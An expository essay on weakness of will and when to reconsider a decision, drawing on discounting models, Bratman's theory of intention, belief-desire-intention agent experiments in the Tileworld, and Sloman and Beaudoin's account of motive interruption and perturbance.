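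An agent that always looks the same short distance ahead can do very badly. Lattimore and Hutter imagine one that cares only about the present step and the next. It can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on as it waits. At the first step it plans to collect 2/3 at the second, but at the second it sees 3/4 one step away and waits again. It keeps waiting forever and receives nothing. An exponential discounter that kept 90% of a reward's value per step would stop and take the 3/4. Yet the agent that waits forever never acts against its current judgment, and it never resolved to withstand a temptation.

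An agent with limited computing power can look only so far ahead, which can cause this kind of inconsistency, but the harm need not be great. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the first self's loss from later changes of plan is at most the sum of the differences between the weights that successive selves use, plus an arbitrarily small amount. Rounding errors therefore cause little loss, and so does ignoring everything beyond a sufficiently distant point. They add that game-playing programs with a fixed search depth seldom show serious inconsistency, presumably because most strategic games do not keep offering a better reward for waiting. Limited computing power also does not force an agent to discount hyperbolically, since an exponential discounter needs to remember only one number. Hyperbolic discounting in people is therefore not enough to defend the inevitability claim.

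The theorem is more troubling for an agent that can revise its ultimate standard. The argument about pairs of dates also applies to pairs of goods. If Ruth changes how much weight she gives work relative to leisure, there is some choice between them that she would now make differently. An agent that can change its standard can therefore reverse its plans without learning anything new about its options. This does not mean that it can act against the judgment it holds at the time, or that every such reversal is a failure.

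A person who expects to change her ranking can prepare for it by grouping many choices under one rule, or by using one of two strategies that Strotz describes. In *precommitment* she removes the later option, as Ruth might by lending her television to a neighbour, or attaches a penalty to it. Strotz thought people would do this more often if they were less uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, because that uncertainty makes them willing to give something up to keep their options open. In *consistent planning* she leaves the options open and chooses the best of the plans she will actually follow.

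Lattimore and Hutter treat consistent planning as a game between an agent's successive selves. In one of their examples, the agent can take 4 units now, or take 1 unit now and leave the rest to its next self. The next self can then take 3 units at the second step, or 1 unit at the second step and 3 at the third. The first self weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2, so it values taking 4 units now at 8, and the other two outcomes at 5 and 9. The next self weights the last two steps 3 and 1, so it would take the 3 units at the second step. The first self should therefore take the 4 units now. It makes no plan that it will later abandon, but it misses the outcome worth 9 because it cannot rely on its next self to choose it.

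### When uncertainty makes a reversal reasonable

Some apparent impatience may be a sound response to risk. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, starts from the fact that a delayed reward may never arrive. The chance per day of losing it is called the *hazard rate*. If Ruth knows that this rate is a constant *λ*, the reward survives for *t* days with probability e^(−*λt*), so she should discount it exponentially. If she does not know the rate, she has to average over the possible rates. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that this average takes exactly the hyperbolic form 1/(1 + *kt*) when the probability density for each rate *λ* is (1/*k*)e^(−*λ*/*k*).

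A simpler case shows why. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be safe, with a 90% chance of surviving each day, or risky, with a 10% chance. Its chance of surviving the first day is 50%. If it survives, it is probably safe, so its chance of surviving the second day is 82%. Waiting the first day therefore reduces the chance of getting the reward much more than waiting the second.

However, this does not explain why Ruth changes her mind between Monday and Thursday. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that Sozou compares two decisions, one about near rewards and one about distant ones. A person who waits for a reward and sees that it has not disappeared should conclude that the hazard rate is lower than she feared. In the example of 60 and 100 units, ten days without a loss would reduce *k* from 1 to 1/11. At the moment of choice, she would then value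 the larger reward at 91.7 and the smaller at 60, so she would still wait.

Dasgupta and Maskin derive a reversal within a single decision from uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can watch only one of two bushes, a raspberry or a blackberry. The blackberries contain more calories but will probably ripen later. Either crop may ripen early, and crows may eat the fruit at any time. As days pass and neither crop ripens, both lose their chance of ripening early. This lowers the expected value of the blackberries more, because they contain more calories and their expected ripening date is further off. The bird may therefore do best to watch the blackberries first and switch to the raspberries later.

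Suppose, using invented numbers, that the raspberries are worth 60 and the blackberries 100. Each crop has an even chance of ripening today. If they don't, the raspberries will ripen tomorrow and the blackberries the day after, and the fruit has a 50% chance of surviving the crows each night. In the morning, the expected value is 62.5 for the blackberries and 45 for the raspberries. If neither crop has ripened by evening, these values fall to 25 and 30, so the bird should switch to the raspberries.

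The bird changes its plan because it has learned that the fruit did not ripen early. Dasgupta and Maskin call this a preference reversal, but, like Ruth's change of plan after the client's call, it is not weakness of will. The reversal also depends on each crop's chance of ripening early. If only the raspberries could ripen early, only they would lose that chance as time passed, so the bird would have no reason to switch to them.

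The same tendency can mislead an animal in unusual conditions. Dasgupta and Maskin suppose that an animal can tell how large a reward is and roughly when to expect it, but not how likely it is to come early. Evolution would then give the animal an urge that suits the typical case. In the pigeon experiments they discuss, food never came early, so switching to the smaller reward was a mistake. Many of the pigeons that had chosen the larger reward switched anyway, and a large fraction of the frequent switchers later learned to peck a key that prevented switching. This might support the optimality claim, since an urge that is easy to follow and usually right would produce some lapses. But Dasgupta and Maskin do not show that such an urge would do better than a gap-free design with the same limits. They are puzzled that animals do not turn the urge off once they have learned that it misleads them,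 and they suggest that the necessary mechanism may require too many resources.

If learning can reverse a choice, a change of plans does not prove that someone is time-inconsistent. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, reconsider a well-known experiment by Read and van Leeuwen. People chose a healthy snack about 50% of the time when choosing a week ahead, but only about 20% of the time when they were unexpectedly allowed to choose again. Suppose a person choosing in advance knows there is a 20% chance that she will be so full on the day that the healthy snack is better by 5 units, and an 80% chance that the unhealthy one will be better by 1 unit. On average the healthy snack is better by 0.2 units, so she should choose it in advance. On the day, she should switch to the unhealthy snack four times out of five, even though her standard has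 not changed.

Strack and Taubinsky prove that, for a wide class of preferences, a time-consistent agent could produce almost any pattern of revisions. The exception is when people prefer one option in advance and then always prefer the other, which experimenters rarely observe. In an invented example, people plan to divide a task equally between two days, but when the first day comes they assign that day only 45% of the work on average. Depending on what we assume they learn and when, *β* could be anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, where 1 would mean no inconsistency. We can therefore learn little from experiments of this kind about how often people weaken, though this doesn't show that people are consistent.

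### Two accounts of the changed verdict

In Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, Heinzelmann defends discounting as a model of much weak-willed behaviour. A woman knows that overeating at dinner will ruin her sleep, so she resolves to skip dessert. At dinner the dessert is close and the good night's sleep is still hours away, so she now values the dessert more and orders it. Heinzelmann adds that the woman probably discounts sleep more steeply than food. The reversal does not require this difference, which under exponential discounting would make sleep relatively more attractive as dinner approached.

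Heinzelmann also describes a limit of the model. In the economic framework behind it, people by definition choose what they prefer and prefer what they value most. The model therefore cannot account for someone who orders dessert while sincerely telling her friends that she would rather sleep well. Ruth's original evening is a case of this kind, so it needs another explanation, such as separate processes within her that value the options differently.

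The model also doesn't easily explain why a child who decides to wait for a second marshmallow gives up after a while. The second marshmallow gets closer as the child waits, so it should become more attractive. Heinzelmann recommends richer models, such as Dasgupta and Maskin's, that allow for uncertainty or bodily impulses. A child who had hoped the experimenter would come back early might reasonably become discouraged when that doesn't happen.

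Neil Levy, writing in the same roundtable, doubts that any single mechanism explains every case. His example is Nessa, who thinks she judges that she ought to work on a paper she has promised, but watches Netflix instead. She may be wrong about her own judgment, since people often learn what they judge from what they are inclined to say. Levy once explained some lapses by the depletion of self-control, but he lost confidence in that explanation after crucial experiments failed to replicate. He now suggests that in some cases Nessa did judge that she should work and then changed her mind. Following Holton, he calls this *judgment shift*.

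Levy bases the idea on research into addiction. Dopamine cells in the midbrain respond strongly to unexpected signs that a reward is available. He describes such a sign as an error in the brain's predictions, because the person had expected not to take the reward now. The brain can reduce the error by changing what she does or by changing her judgment. A person who had decided not to drink may now judge that she should not drink except after an especially trying day, and that today has been one. Drugs raise dopamine directly, so the signal is stronger in addiction, but Levy thinks a weaker version may occur in ordinary temptation. He calls this extension doubly speculative, since even the evidence about addiction fits other explanations.

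The two accounts differ about when the change should happen. If nearness alone changes Ruth's ranking, she should prefer the film from Thursday morning, even in an office with no screen. If a cue changes her judgment, she should still prefer to write until something reminds her of the film. An experimenter could test this by varying the delay and the cue separately. The poor predictions in the study of reversals give some reason to look beyond delay, but the study asked about hypothetical money and offered no tempting cues, so it does not support Levy's account in particular.

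### Whether a reversal is a gap

If Ruth acts on her new judgment, she is not akratic, and if on Monday she merely preferred or expected to write, she had no resolution to break. So she is weak-willed without being akratic only if she had resolved to write and gave up that resolution without good reason.

One might say she has a good reason, because the film really is better by her present standard. Strotz thought it hard to find a neutral position from which to choose between a person's earlier and later standards. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest divides the income from an estate each year, then dies and leaves the next in charge. No brother's way of dividing it has a special claim to be the family's. Even so, Strotz would trust a person to weigh two future dates against each other as long as neither was close. He worried mainly about choices that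 bring immediate satisfaction but make the person worse off later. His view therefore favours Ruth's judgment on Monday.

A stronger reason is that she made the resolution because she expected to want the film more on Thursday, so she had already taken that desire into account. If a desire she had foreseen were enough to justify giving up, every resolution would lapse just when she needed it, and nobody could ever break one. The client's call is different because she did not know about it when she made the resolution.

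It is harder to say what she should do if she concludes on Thursday that she has been giving work too much weight for years, since this could be an insight or an excuse. But she can ask herself what she would choose now for the same evening next week. If her standard has really changed, she should prefer the film then too. A hyperbolic discounter with *k* = 1 would prefer the film tonight but the report next week, by 11.1 to 7.5. If Ruth also prefers the report for next week, she has not changed her mind about work, and she prefers the film tonight only because it is near.

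## When to reopen a decision and when to stand by it

Asking what she would choose for next week may help Ruth tell an insight from an excuse, but it requires her to rethink her decision when the film is about to start. *Reconsideration* means reopening a decision already made, which is not the same as changing it. If Ruth had not reopened her decision, the nearness of the film could not have changed it. But an agent that never reopened a decision would keep writing a report after the client had cancelled it. Ruth therefore needs a way to tell, before she thinks a decision through again, whether to reopen it.

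### Why a limited agent needs stable intentions

Michael Bratman's theory of intention starts from the fact that thinking takes time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out that a real agent cannot work out at every instant which action would be best, as an agent without limits might. The longer it deliberates, the more likely the world is to change and undermine the assumptions it started from.

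Intentions reduce how much an agent needs to deliberate. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), illustrates Bratman's theory with someone who plans to feed a family of four for a weekend. Once she intends to cook pasta on Saturday, she has to work out how to get the ingredients, but she can ignore music shops. Her plan is partial, in that it includes buying cheese but not how many grams, and she can settle such details later. Intentions also help people coordinate with others and with their own later selves. If a colleague has agreed to proofread Ruth's report at ten, he is relying on her not to rethink her evening plans at nine.

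An agent gets these benefits only if it does not rethink its plans whenever a new option turns up. Bratman and his co-authors therefore proposed that it ignore options that conflict with its plans, unless a separate check, the *filter override*, lets one through. In Cariani's example, you have booked a train and a hotel to see a Broadway musical when one of your favourite artists announces a concert nearer home. If the concert passes the check, you deliberate about it, and you may still decide to see the musical.

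An agent cannot decide when to reopen a decision by judging each case on its merits. As Cohen and Handfield observe, she would first have to judge whether to reconsider, and before that whether to consider that question, and so on. Bratman answers that people mostly rely on habits, and that we should assess these habits by their consequences. If Ruth keeps writing without thinking about the film, she is rational as long as she is following a habit about when to reconsider that is reasonable for her to have. This is a *two-tier* theory, because the habit is justified by its benefits and in turn justifies what she does on a particular evening. But Bratman adds that if it is obvious to a reflective agent that reconsidering would be worthwhile, she should reconsider even if that breaks a useful habit.

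### Resolutions and the temptations they anticipate

Holton applies the two-tier theory to temptation. Many intentions are easy to give up. You intend to get a drink of water only as long as you are thirsty, so you do nothing wrong by giving up that intention when your thirst goes away. A diner who keeps changing her order for no good reason is capricious, in Holton's terms, but not weak-willed, because she has not broken a resolution. On his view, a person with willpower usually avoids weighing the temptation against her resolution at all, rather than weighing them and finding the resolution better supported.

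Holton suggests, provisionally, when it is rational to have each tendency. As Cohen and Handfield report his principles, a person should tend *not* to reconsider if

- she faces the very temptations that the resolution was meant to overcome, or
- her judgment will be worse than it was when she made the resolution.

She should tend to reconsider if

- her reasons for the resolution no longer hold,
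- circumstances differ in an important way from what she expected, or
- she made an important mistake in the reasoning that led to it.

These principles work well in clear cases. Ruth should not reopen her decision just because the film looks good, but she should reopen it if the client moves the deadline or she finds she misread the date.

But both sets of conditions can hold at once. Holton recognises this, and says that tempted people often have good reason to think something has changed, because meeting a temptation does teach them something. He thinks they have to learn from experience which tendency to trust, and that those prone to self-deception should lean towards not reconsidering.

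Cohen and Handfield think two-tier theories make it too easy to be rational. Suppose a patient about to undergo a painful procedure has just learned that she fears pain more than she realised, so a tendency to reconsider would be useful. She is also frightened, and therefore a poor judge, so a tendency to carry on would be useful too. Whichever she does, she acts on a useful tendency, and a two-tier theory therefore implies that she is rational. Adding finer conditions until only one tendency applies would not help, because the theory would eventually become the claim that an act is rational if it benefits the agent, and the tendencies would no longer explain anything.

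Their own account treats the capacity for resolve, which is the capacity to stop deliberating, as part of being an agent. A person needs it to keep an intention and sometimes to form one. In their example, a diner struggles to choose between several good dishes and orders the salmon. She knows that other dishes will pass her table and tempt her to think again. Her judgment may be excellent each time, but if she acted on every new judgment, she would keep calling back the waiter, and the more alternatives she thought about, the less she would enjoy the salmon. Someone who never stopped deliberating would be even worse off, since her reasoning would never lead her to act. Their extreme case is Dostoevsky's underground man, who says he has never been able to begin or finish anything.

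They then distinguish between kinds of change in judgment. A would-be jogger may decide to start tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes, prefer to start the day after, merely because the day has arrived. Or he may have picked Tuesday arbitrarily, with no more reason to run then than on Wednesday. In both cases they think he should stand firm, because otherwise he may never run. But if he learns that the health benefits of jogging were greatly exaggerated, they think he should reconsider, provided that this is his real reason and not an excuse for laziness.

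On their view, the test is whether resolve benefits a *typical* individual in such cases. A lucky person who benefited every time she gave in would still be irresolute. This test avoids the problem of the frightened patient only if we can say which kind of case hers is, which is hard because her fear of pain looks like both new information and a mere effect of the moment. The test also ties the account to creatures like us, because a new kind of agent has no typical member to serve as a standard. Even if every agent must sometimes stop deliberating, it does not follow that every agent will sometimes stop too late.

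### Staying on course by changing goals

An agent may drop one intention after another and still be steadfast. Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, takes the central mark of agency to be staying on course when things push the agent off it. Wind may blow aside a ball kicked across a car park, but a person walking to her car allows for the wind and goes round the children in her way. Reasons can also push an agent off course. One of Millgram's friends has decided to keep some time free of tasks each week for the sake of her sanity, but there can always be a convincing reason to give it up, such as a colleague's injury or a crashed hard drive. If she could not resist such reasons, she would never have any free time.

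An agent can stay on course while changing its goals. A politician committed to serving his constituents over many years has to adapt to one political emergency after another, and Millgram says he will do this by regularly replacing his goals, and even his principles. Millgram calls what an agent carries through its *mission* rather than its goal, because a goal has a finish line and the politician never finishes serving his constituents. The politician also keeps revising his idea of what serving them involves.

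Ruth did something similar when she dropped the report and wrote the client a one-page summary. Someone counting abandoned goals would have recorded a failure, though she was doing what she had set out to do. But the vaguer a mission is, the more she can use it to excuse. If her mission is to live a balanced life, she can justify watching almost any film on almost any evening. A resolution is useful partly because it is specific enough for her to notice when she has broken it.

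Millgram also argues that no way of organising an agent keeps it on course in every environment. Planners of Bratman's kind do well where other people's plans are fairly stable and there is money to absorb surprises, but badly where small unexpected expenses keep upsetting their plans, or in the chaos of a failed state. An agent that does more of whatever is going well can carry on after its old goals have become irrelevant, but drugs that act directly on its feelings can trap it. Millgram doubts that we understand what would keep an agent committed to the same mission if it changed its whole organisation to suit each new environment. A goal-driven agent cares about its mission because of its goals, and after the change it might not have any. If he is right that success depends on the environment, then whether an agent should stand by its decisions is partly an empirical question, which researchers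 can study by varying the agent and its environment separately.

### Reconsideration in software

Programmers turned Bratman's theory into the *belief-desire-intention* architecture, a design for software agents that store beliefs, desires and intentions separately. *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) sets out its basic cycle. The agent takes in an observation, updates its beliefs, and runs a function called "reconsider", which returns yes or no. If the answer is yes, the agent lists its options, chooses its intentions again, and makes a new plan if the old one no longer fits. It then carries out the next action in its plan and starts the cycle again. If the answer is no, it goes straight to the next action. Ideally, the function returns yes only when deliberating would change the agent's intentions.

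Researchers have compared such functions in the Tileworld, a simulated grid that Pollack and Ringuette introduced in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). Holes worth different numbers of points appear and disappear, and the agent scores by pushing tiles into them while avoiding obstacles. In their version of the filter override, an agent heading for one hole reconsiders when another appears if the new hole is worth more than the current one by at least a set margin. With a large margin the agent nearly always keeps going, while a sufficiently negative margin makes it consider every new hole. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best policy to depend on the environment.

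Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler Tileworld and a simpler rule based only on time. A *cautious* agent reconsidered at every tick, a *bold* agent reconsidered only when it had completed its current intention, and a third kind reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

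Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated and extended this work in a version of Tileworld where the agent also had to refuel and could stockpile tiles. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 ticks for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate, and the difference was statistically significant except at the slowest and fastest rates. At the slowest, scores varied widely because an agent sometimes had time for every task, and at the fastest, both agents did very badly.

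As the world sped up, the advantage of commitment grew, peaked and then shrank. Pollack attributes this to two effects that both increase with the rate of change. An agent that stops to think has less time left to act, which favours commitment. But an agent that ignores new options loses more with each missed opportunity, because it can complete fewer tasks overall. In her experiment the second effect never outweighed the first, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents did best in the fastest worlds. The agents differed, though, because Pollack's most committed agent seldom reconsidered before completing its plan but had an override for important options, which a strictly bold agent lacks.

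Schut and Wooldridge added an agent that adjusts its own level of commitment. Their agents moved around a grid 20 squares wide and filled a hole just by reaching it. Each hole was worth 10 points and lasted between 240 and 960 time steps. The researchers varied the speed of the world relative to the agent from 1 to 80, and set the time needed to make a plan at 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps and measured each agent's score as a fraction of the score it could have achieved.

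When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one until the relative speed of the world reached about 28, and worse at higher speeds. Schut and Wooldridge say this agrees with the intuition that one should stick to a plan in a stable world, but that intuition doesn't explain why replanning would do any harm when it takes no time. It is easier to understand why slow planning hurt the cautious agent most, since an agent that plans for four steps before every move spends four fifths of its time planning.

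The adaptive agent treats deliberation as one more action, worth taking if its expected benefit exceeds its cost in time. In practice it uses a simple estimate. It keeps going if

distance to the intended hole < average distance to all squares ÷ estimated number of new holes,

and otherwise it reconsiders. If the average distance is 10 steps and about two holes have appeared since it last deliberated, it keeps going towards a hole 3 steps away but thinks again about one 7 steps away. With free planning, this agent beat both the others at every speed. With the slowest planning, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves, which is an advantage only if moving costs something. It reconsidered more readily when the world changed faster, and also when planning took longer, because more could happen while it was making a plan.

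These experiments support Bratman's claim that commitment can be worthwhile when thinking takes time. They cannot measure weakness of will, because nothing in the Tileworld tempts the agent. When Schut and Wooldridge's agent reconsiders, it always picks the nearest hole, which is the best choice by its own standard. Reconsidering needlessly may waste a few steps, but it never leads the agent to give up a good intention for a bad one. Studies of when people persist and when they switch have to account for both wasted effort and bad switches.

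### Cariani's rule

Cariani argues that any rule for reconsidering must take much less effort to apply than deliberation, or an agent might as well deliberate all the time. He infers that the rule must sometimes be wrong, because if the agent always went on to choose the option the rule let through, deliberation would be unnecessary.

He finds fault with each of the earlier rules. A rule based on time ignores what has happened, though agents have reason to reconsider when the world or their own desires change. A rule based on points works only in the Tileworld, and not always there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent wants to reach 100 points as soon as possible. It has 95 and is walking towards a distant hole worth 10 when a hole worth 5 opens next to it. Filling the new hole would let it finish sooner, but under this rule the agent ignores that hole because it is worth fewer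 points. A rule could instead compare the overall desirability of the two options, but working that out is most of deliberation, so the rule would save little effort.

Schut and Wooldridge's estimate takes little computation, but Cariani doubts that it measures the value of deliberating, because it leaves out how many points the new holes are worth and how close they are. He also sees little reason to call it reasoning about reasoning, since the agent is only running a basic test on its surroundings. He doesn't object to simple tests as such, and he agrees with Bratman that reconsideration doesn't usually result from deliberation.

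Cariani proposes that an agent should look at the separate factors that make an option desirable, and only at those it can assess at little or no cost. He calls these *known determinants*. In the Tileworld, they might be a hole's points and its distance. The agent reconsiders if, for at least one known determinant *i*,

*d*ᵢ(new option) − *d*ᵢ(current intention) > *τ*ᵢ,

where *d*ᵢ measures how well an option does on that determinant and *τ*ᵢ is a threshold set for it. The new option must also answer the same question as the current intention, such as "Which hole should I fill?" A hole worth many more points would get the agent's attention, and so might one that was much closer. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case in which points are the only determinant.

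The proposal is more general than the earlier rules, but Cariani has not tested it in simulations, which he says are urgently needed. It also depends on the list of determinants. An agent that needs only a few more points to finish might overlook a small hole because it is not valuable or close enough to pass either threshold. Cariani would then make reaching the target a separate determinant. If the designer has to add a determinant for every such case, the list may grow until checking it takes substantial computation.

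Temptation is a harder problem because a tempting option is usually much better in some respect that the agent can see immediately. Ruth knows without deliberating that the film would be more enjoyable than the report. If enjoyment this evening is one of her known determinants, Cariani's rule would require her to reconsider whenever there was something good to watch, which is when Holton thinks she should not. The rule gives each determinant its own threshold, so she could avoid this by setting a very high one for enjoyment on evenings when she has resolved to work. But she would then also ignore the rare pleasure that is worth a late report, such as her favourite singer's only concert in the city.

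### What the best threshold gives up

A simple model shows what an agent gains and loses by moving its threshold for reopening decisions. Suppose that each time Ruth might reopen a decision, she gets a rough impression, of strength *x*, of how much has changed since she made it. This strength is normally distributed with a variance of 1. Its mean is 0 if her reasons have not changed and *d* if they have, so a larger *d* means a clearer signal. She reopens the decision if *x* is above a threshold *c*. She can make two kinds of error: reopening the decision when her reasons have not changed (a *needless reopening*) and carrying on when they have (a *miss*).

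If she raises *c* slightly, she avoids some needless reopenings but misses some real changes. At the best threshold, the expected saving from the one equals the expected loss from the other. This happens when an impression of strength *c* is exactly *B* times as likely after a real change as it is without one, where

*B* = odds against a change × (cost of a needless reopening ÷ cost of a miss).

For two normal distributions with a variance of 1, the ratio of these likelihoods at *c* is e^(*dc* − *d*²/2). Setting it equal to *B* and solving for *c* gives

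*c* = *d*/2 + ln(*B*)/*d*.

Ruth should therefore set a higher threshold if changes are rare, if reopening is expensive, or if misses do little harm.

Suppose that real changes occur on 20 of 100 occasions, so the odds against a change are 4 to 1. Suppose also that a miss does 4 units of harm and a needless reopening does 1. Then *B* = 1, and the best threshold is halfway between the two means.

| Policy | Needless reopenings | Misses | Total cost |
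|---|---|---|---|
| Never reopen | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Always reopen | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| *d* = 2, threshold 1 | about 13 | about 3 | about 25 |
| *d* = 4, threshold 2 | about 2 | about 0.5 | about 4 |

With either signal, the best policy includes some needless reopenings. If a miss were only as bad as a needless reopening, *B* would be 4. With *d* = 2, Ruth should raise her threshold to about 1.7, and she would have about 4 needless reopenings and 8 misses. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a clearer signal reduces both.

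Temptation can also distort the signal. Suppose that on evenings with a good film, Ruth's impressions of how much things have changed are all too high by 1. If she keeps her threshold at 1, she will needlessly reopen her decision on half of the 80 occasions without a real change, or 40 times instead of 13. If she raises it to 2, she is back to 13 needless reopenings and 3 misses. This supports Holton's advice to be slower to reconsider when tempted, provided that she can tell when she is tempted and roughly how much it affects her.

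Neither kind of error is itself a judgment-action gap. If Ruth misses a change, she acts on a decision she has not reconsidered, which makes her too rigid but not weak. If she reopens a decision needlessly, she may confirm it and lose ten minutes. She breaks her resolution only if she then gives in to temptation. If she gives in three times in ten, her 13 needless reopenings lead to about 4 broken resolutions. With the clearer signal, 2 needless reopenings would lead to fewer than one. If she could always deliberate soundly after reopening a decision, she would break no resolutions this way, however poor her signal.

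Better deliberation would even make it sensible to reconsider more often. Suppose a needless reopening does 0.4 units of harm through lost time and, on average, 0.6 through giving in. If Ruth no longer gave in, *B* would fall to 0.4. With *d* = 2, her best threshold would drop from 1 to about 0.54. She would then reopen about 24 decisions needlessly instead of 13, and miss between 1 and 2 real changes instead of 3, but she would break no resolutions.

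For an agent that sometimes gives in, the best threshold still does better than complete rigidity, but this supports the optimality claim only if sounder deliberation is unavailable or too demanding. The model does not establish the inevitability claim either. An agent with a fixed signal keeps making errors because the model assumes normally distributed noise, and two normal distributions always overlap. Some real signals, such as a call from the client, are almost impossible to mistake, and an agent that learned to read the others better might make fewer and fewer errors.

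## How new goals interrupt a plan the agent still endorses

Some interruptions have nothing to do with the plan they interrupt. If Ruth smells smoke while writing her report, she has learned nothing about the report, and finishing it is still the best plan for her evening, but she must leave her desk. An agent with several goals therefore needs a mechanism that allows urgent matters to interrupt it, and the same mechanism may also allow trivial interruptions.

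### Why a queue is not enough

Early computer programs that simulated human thinking mostly pursued a single goal, which they broke into smaller and smaller tasks that all served it. The psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that human thinking almost always serves several motives at once. Simon (1967) set out to answer Neisser in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*. Simon assumed that a mind can attend to only a few things at a time, and asked how it could still serve many independent needs.

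An agent could put its goals in a queue, finishing one before starting the next. Simon thought this would work if the goals together took up only a small part of the time available, and if each arose long enough before it became critical. Hunger, for example, has to start while an animal still has the reserves to search for food. The agent also needs a way to end each task, or the first would hold up the rest. It might stop when it has succeeded, when the result is good enough, after a certain time, or when everything it has tried has failed.

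A queue fails when a new goal cannot wait for the current task to end. If a fire breaks out, Ruth cannot spend three more hours finishing a report before she deals with it. Simon concluded that the agent needs an interrupt system, in which one process watches for urgent conditions while the main work goes on, or alternates with that work so quickly that the effect is the same. When this process detects something urgent, it must be able to halt the work. The agent may resume the work later or abandon it.

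According to Simon, interruptions come from surprising events such as loud noises, from bodily needs, and from associations in memory, as when a stray thought makes someone anxious. He identified the interrupt system with much of what people call emotion, and considered it mostly useful. For example, a trained soldier who hears aircraft approaching stops what he is doing and carries out an elaborate drill. But an intense and persistent stimulus may keep interrupting even while the agent responds to it, so that the agent neither finishes its earlier task nor deals properly with the interruption.

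### Insistence comes before importance

Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher made Simon's problem part of a theory of how a whole mind must be organised. In *Why robots will have emotions* (1981), they argued that a newly triggered motive can disturb processes that other motives have already started. Luc Beaudoin, who worked with Sloman at Birmingham, later described the steps in more detail.

Motives can arise at any time, without the agent deciding to have them. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) defines a motive's *insistence* as a quick, rough measure of its importance and urgency. A filter admits the motive to deliberation if its insistence is above a threshold, and blocks it otherwise. The threshold rises when the agent is busy with something important. *Mental Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, 2020) gives the example of a hungry robot that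 comes across a rare source of energy while under attack. The robot may form a motive to approach the source but never consider it, because the attack has raised the threshold too high.

Slower processes assess the motives that get through. They estimate how much a goal matters, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A step towards a very important goal may matter little if other steps would do as well. They also estimate urgency. At a quarter to five, someone who wants to catch the five o'clock train has fifteen minutes before it is too late, whereas a student who loses 5 points for each day a paper is late faces a loss that grows gradually. They also assess what the goal would require and whether the present situation makes it unusually easy to achieve. The agent can then adopt the goal, postpone it or reject it.

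The agent cannot reverse this order, because the filter is there to spare the slow processes and would be useless if they had to run first. Insistence must therefore depend on signs that the agent can check without deliberating, and such signs are sometimes misleading.

### When a rejected motive keeps coming back

Beaudoin and Sloman proposed studying these processes in a simulated nursery. A machine called the nursemaid looks after robot babies by sending orders to simpler robots, the nannies. Babies can fall into ditches, run out of charge, fall ill, or injure one another when too many are in one place. The nursemaid receives more reports of problems than it can respond to.

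Suppose, with invented rules and numbers, that the insistence of a rescue depends only on how close the baby is to a ditch, and that the filter's threshold is 5. The nursemaid is planning how to recharge several babies when it receives a report of a baby one step from a ditch. The goal of rescuing it has an insistence of 8, so it passes the filter. The nursemaid examines the report, finds that a nanny is already holding the baby, and rejects the goal. But the nanny stays where it is, so the next report produces the same goal with the same insistence and interrupts the nursemaid again. Meanwhile, another baby is falling dangerously ill. The goal of treating it has an insistence of only 4, because the quick rule for illness is poor, so the nursemaid never considers it. Raising the threshold to 9 would keep out the false alarm, but would also keep out a real alarm about a baby that nobody was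 holding.

A designer could fix this case by having the quick rule check whether a nanny is holding the baby. But each further check takes time, and the rule will always leave something out.

Suppose the nursemaid can also supervise its own deliberation and decides to ignore the held baby for ten minutes. If the goal keeps getting its attention anyway, the nursemaid is in *perturbance*. Beaudoin and colleagues define this as a state in which motives tend to disrupt or otherwise influence an agent's deliberation, even if the agent were to try to prevent it. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, describe it as a partial or total loss of control of attention. In *Why You Can’t Stop Thinking About Them*, Beaudoin says he coined the word in 1992 because there was too much confusion about the word "emotion".

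An agent can be in this state without trying to resist, since the definition concerns what would happen if it did. The motive may only slow other work, or take up some of the agent's attention, without stopping it. The motive may even be completely unimportant, like a tune that someone cannot get out of her head.

The main human examples are grief and infatuation. Beaudoin and colleagues quote the diary of an infatuated person whose every thought returned to the same person, however hard the writer tried to direct it elsewhere. In grief, an attachment formed over years keeps producing motives about someone who has died. These descriptions fit the theory well, but its supporters chose them to illustrate it, so they are not a severe test. In *Commentary on "Towards a design-based analysis of emotional episodes"*, Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996) object that the theory reduces grief's role to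 a need for mental reorganisation and neglects other functions it may have. If they are right, some of the time a mourner loses to grief may not be the result of a malfunction.

Lloyd describes a milder case in *Commentary on “Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes”*. He was puzzling over his reply to Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin while his one-year-old daughter played with a cabinet door. He thought how terrible it would be to lose someone he loved, felt a pang of love for her, and stopped thinking about the paper. Lloyd counts such feelings as perturbances. Strictly, one interruption does not show this, because he might have been able to return to the paper at once if he had tried.

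### What the argument needs

In *Emotions*, Sloman (1990) claims that agents with limited resources and many changing motives in a complex, largely unpredictable world need mechanisms that are "INCIDENTALLY" capable of producing emotional states. Beaudoin and colleagues compare perturbance to *thrashing*, in which a computer with too many tasks and too few resources spends most of its effort switching between tasks. Overload may cause a computer to thrash even though no one designed it to.

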